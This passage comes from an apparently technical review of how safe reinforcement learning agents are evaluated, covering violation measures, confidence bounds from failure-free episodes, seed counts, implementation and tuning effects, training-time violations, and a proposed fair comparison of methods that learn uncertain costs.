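| B | 98% of episodes clean, 2% unsafe for all 1,000 steps | 2.0% | 20 | 2% |
| C | 5 unsafe steps, then a fall that ends the episode at step 100 | 5.0% | 5 | 100% |

All three agents meet a limit of 25. A has the lowest share of unsafe steps, C has the lowest mean cost, and B has by far the fewest failed episodes. If an unsafe step means brushing against a wall, A may be acceptable. If every unsafe step could injure someone, A endangers people in every episode, while B does so in one episode out of fifty. But each of B's failed episodes has a cost 40 times the limit, and the mean cost does not show this. These episodes are an extreme case of the heavy tail that Li and colleagues describe.

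An evaluation also may not measure what a method is designed to achieve. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) trains an agent with information about which individual states are safe, but evaluates it with the standard offline protocol, which considers only mean cost. The paper acknowledges that its results don't show whether the agent satisfies the constraint in every state. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the cost limit to 0 and reports each method's probability of being safe, marking those below 50%. This measure suits a constraint that the agent should never break, although 50% is a low threshold for such a constraint.

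Rounding can also hide differences. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* treats all methods that violate the constraint on fewer than 1% of steps as equally safe. Over 1,000 steps, an agent with nine unsafe steps would be rated as safe as one with none.

None of these measures shows whether an agent avoided violations through skill or through inactivity. On the harder Goal task with Doggo, seven of the eight safe algorithms that Ji and colleagues tested had a cost of exactly zero. Their returns were between 0.02 and 0.09, compared with 42 for an agent trained without a constraint. Interpreting a violation rate therefore also requires a measure of task performance.

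### What a clean record proves

If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each episode, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a policy completes 100 episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still about 3%. The bound is 26% after 10 such episodes and 0.6% after 500. Showing with the same confidence that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 episodes takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

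Rare disasters also make a measured mean cost unreliable. Suppose 3% of a policy's episodes have a cost of 1,000 and the rest have none. Its true mean cost is 30, which is over a limit of 25, but there is a 74% chance that ten test episodes would show no cost. Ji and colleagues used ten evaluation runs per entry, which is enough to detect an agent that breaks the constraint in most episodes, like A, but not one like B.

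The calculation counts independent episodes, not steps. A hundred episodes of 1,000 steps aren't 100,000 independent trials, because a robot stuck against a pillar may violate the constraint for hundreds of steps in a row.

Episodes from a few trained policies are also weak evidence about the training method. *SGPC* tests each method on 500 episodes, 100 for each of five policies trained with different random seeds. If none of the 500 had a violation, that would be good evidence that those five policies are safe. But even if all five are safe, the method could still produce an unsafe policy up to 45% of the time, at 95% confidence. With three seeds the upper limit is 63%, and with ten it is 26%. A team that plans to retrain the agent for its own robot therefore needs results from more seeds. The number of episodes matters more for a team deploying one of the tested policies.

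All this assumes that the test episodes resemble those the policy will encounter in use. Ji and colleagues caution that results from their simulated tasks may not transfer to complex real-world applications.

### Seeds, code and tuning

Tomilin and colleagues measured how the number of seeds affects the uncertainty in average final scores. They trained eight algorithms, seven of them designed to limit cost, on eight tasks with 20 seeds each. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% above and below the average, compared with 40% for three seeds and 22% for five. Adding seeds beyond five narrowed the interval less, and on the hardest tasks it still extended about 30% either way with all 20.

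An interval from three seeds can be narrow by chance. On two of the eight tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. A reader with only the three-seed results couldn't have known this. Many comparisons between cautious methods use three to five seeds, so small differences between the methods are weak evidence.

Choosing the best seed, as in RLSF's true-cost baseline, also introduces bias. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of six seeds is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. The gap between RLSF and its baseline then includes the luck of the chosen seed as well as any harm from the learned cost.

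The code may affect the reported cost as much as the algorithm does. Ji and colleagues compared their implementations of four algorithms with other published ones. On one Goal task, PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost was 1.50 times the limit in their code and 0.77 times in OpenAI's. On one Button task, FOCOPS's mean cost was 1.21 times the limit in their code and 6.02 times in the original. Comparing a new method with a single implementation of an older one may therefore partly measure the quality of the code.

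Ji and colleagues write that every safe algorithm met the limit on the speed tasks, but their table has four exceptions among 48 results. The largest is TRPO-Lagrangian on the humanoid speed task, with a cost 2.38 times the limit. Two other versions of that algorithm had costs of 0.79 and 0.01 times the limit on the same task. The version at 0.01 earned only 5% of the unconstrained agent's reward, compared with about 70% for the versions at 0.79 and 2.38.

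Tuning can also change how the methods rank. In the box-pushing task of Tomilin and colleagues, FOCOPS had the highest reward until they adjusted one general setting, which limits how much each update can change the policy. The rewards of three other methods then rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, overtaking FOCOPS. For PPO-Lagrangian and two others, the cost stayed near the limit under most settings, so their safety results were more robust than their rewards. Researchers who tune a new method carefully but leave older ones at their default settings could therefore easily exaggerate or hide how much reward is lost to caution.

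Some limits are too loose to test whether a method handles the constraint. On two of the eight easiest-level tasks in the benchmark, even the agent trained without a constraint stayed within the limit.

### Failures during training

Most result tables describe only the policy at the end of training. Tomilin and colleagues also measure how far each method exceeds the limit along the way:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\;0\big)\,dt$$

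where $\hat C(t)$ is the policy's mean episode cost after $t$ steps, $d$ is the limit, and $T_0$ and $T_1$ mark the start and end of training. A value of 0.5 with a limit of 25 means that the cost exceeded the limit by 12.5 on average over training.

Measuring violations during training changes the ranking. P3O, which raises its penalty when the agent exceeds the limit, had the highest reward among safe methods on 8 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, more than any other method. But of the four methods compared, it also exceeded the limit most during training. On the humanoid speed task, its average excess was larger than the limit itself. Three of the four methods exceeded the limit at some point on that task, although all four met it at the end.

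However, CumViol uses means from evaluation runs rather than a count of failures, so an agent that behaved like B throughout training would get a perfect score of zero. A team whose robot breaks when it fails would need the actual number of failures.

The studies behind the four approaches to an uncertain cost differ on all these points.

| Method | What was unknown | Source of the cost signal | Main safety measure | Training failures counted? |
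|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLSF | Cost of a step | Script that reads the true cost | Share of unsafe steps, or mean episode cost | Not in the main table |
| PbCRL | Cost of a step, and the limit | Labels simulated from the true cost | Mean episode cost | Not in the main table |
| CSC | Chance of later failure | Simulator's failure signal | Failures per episode | Yes, plotted without totals |
| USC | Future cost | Simulator's true cost | Mean episode cost | Yes, as a mean |
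| ActSafe | Dynamics | Known cost function | Mean episode cost | Yes, after 200,000 unpenalised steps in the camera tasks |
| SBSRL | Dynamics, and future cost in one version | Known or observed cost | Episode cost against the limit | Yes, after any initial data |
| Robust cross-entropy method | Dynamics and cost of a step | Simulator's violation signal | Number of unsafe steps | Yes, for the first 10,000 steps |
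| Dyna-SAuR | Dynamics | Designer's definition of failure | Total failures | Yes, after the initial data |

RLSF and PbCRL are the only methods in the table that learn the cost from the kind of labels people might give, and the main results for both omit a count of training failures. The other studies measure safety during training, but their agents receive the true signal or know the cost function. The table therefore contains no direct evidence on how many failures it takes to learn a cost from people, which is what a team with an unknown cost would most want to know.

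Simulated evaluators have the same weakness as the ceiling camera in the warehouse example, because a hazard missing from the labels is also missing from the final test. In the box-pushing task of Tomilin and colleagues, the box passes through hazards and only the robot's contacts have a cost. An agent trained and tested there could push a box through every hazard and record no violations, even though the box might knock someone over in a real warehouse.

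### A comparison fit to settle the dispute

The researchers would use one learning algorithm and one codebase, and change only how the agent treats an uncertain cost. One agent would enforce the best estimate, a second would use a critic trained to overestimate, a third would add a margin, and a fourth would apply the worst-case rule to a set of sampled models. All four would learn from the same kind and number of labels. A fifth would train on the true cost, and the paper would report all its seeds. Each agent would get the same amount of tuning. The researchers would first check that an unconstrained agent breaks the limit on every task.

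A thorough evaluation would count failures from the first step of training, including any in the initial data and in the runs shown to labellers. For the final policies, it would report the share of unsafe steps, the mean cost, the share of failed episodes, the cost of the worst episodes and task performance. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% one with reasonable reliability takes about 2,300 episodes per method, and more if results vary widely between seeds.

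Computing time is no longer a good reason to run only three seeds. On a single H100 processor, Tomilin and colleagues completed a 500-million-step PPO run on their robot-arm task in 13 minutes. Testing five agents on eight tasks with ten seeds each would take 400 runs, or less than four days at that speed. Agents that also train cost models and ensembles would take longer, but even ten times as long is about five weeks. Their benchmark doesn't yet include methods that learn a model of the dynamics, and all its current algorithms receive the true cost.

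The labels are harder to get because people would have to supply at least some of them, including mistaken ones. Someone else would then have to judge the final behaviour without using the cost function that produced the simulated labels. A few hundred human judgements of randomly chosen final episodes would at least show whether the simulator's violation rate is close to the rate people would report.
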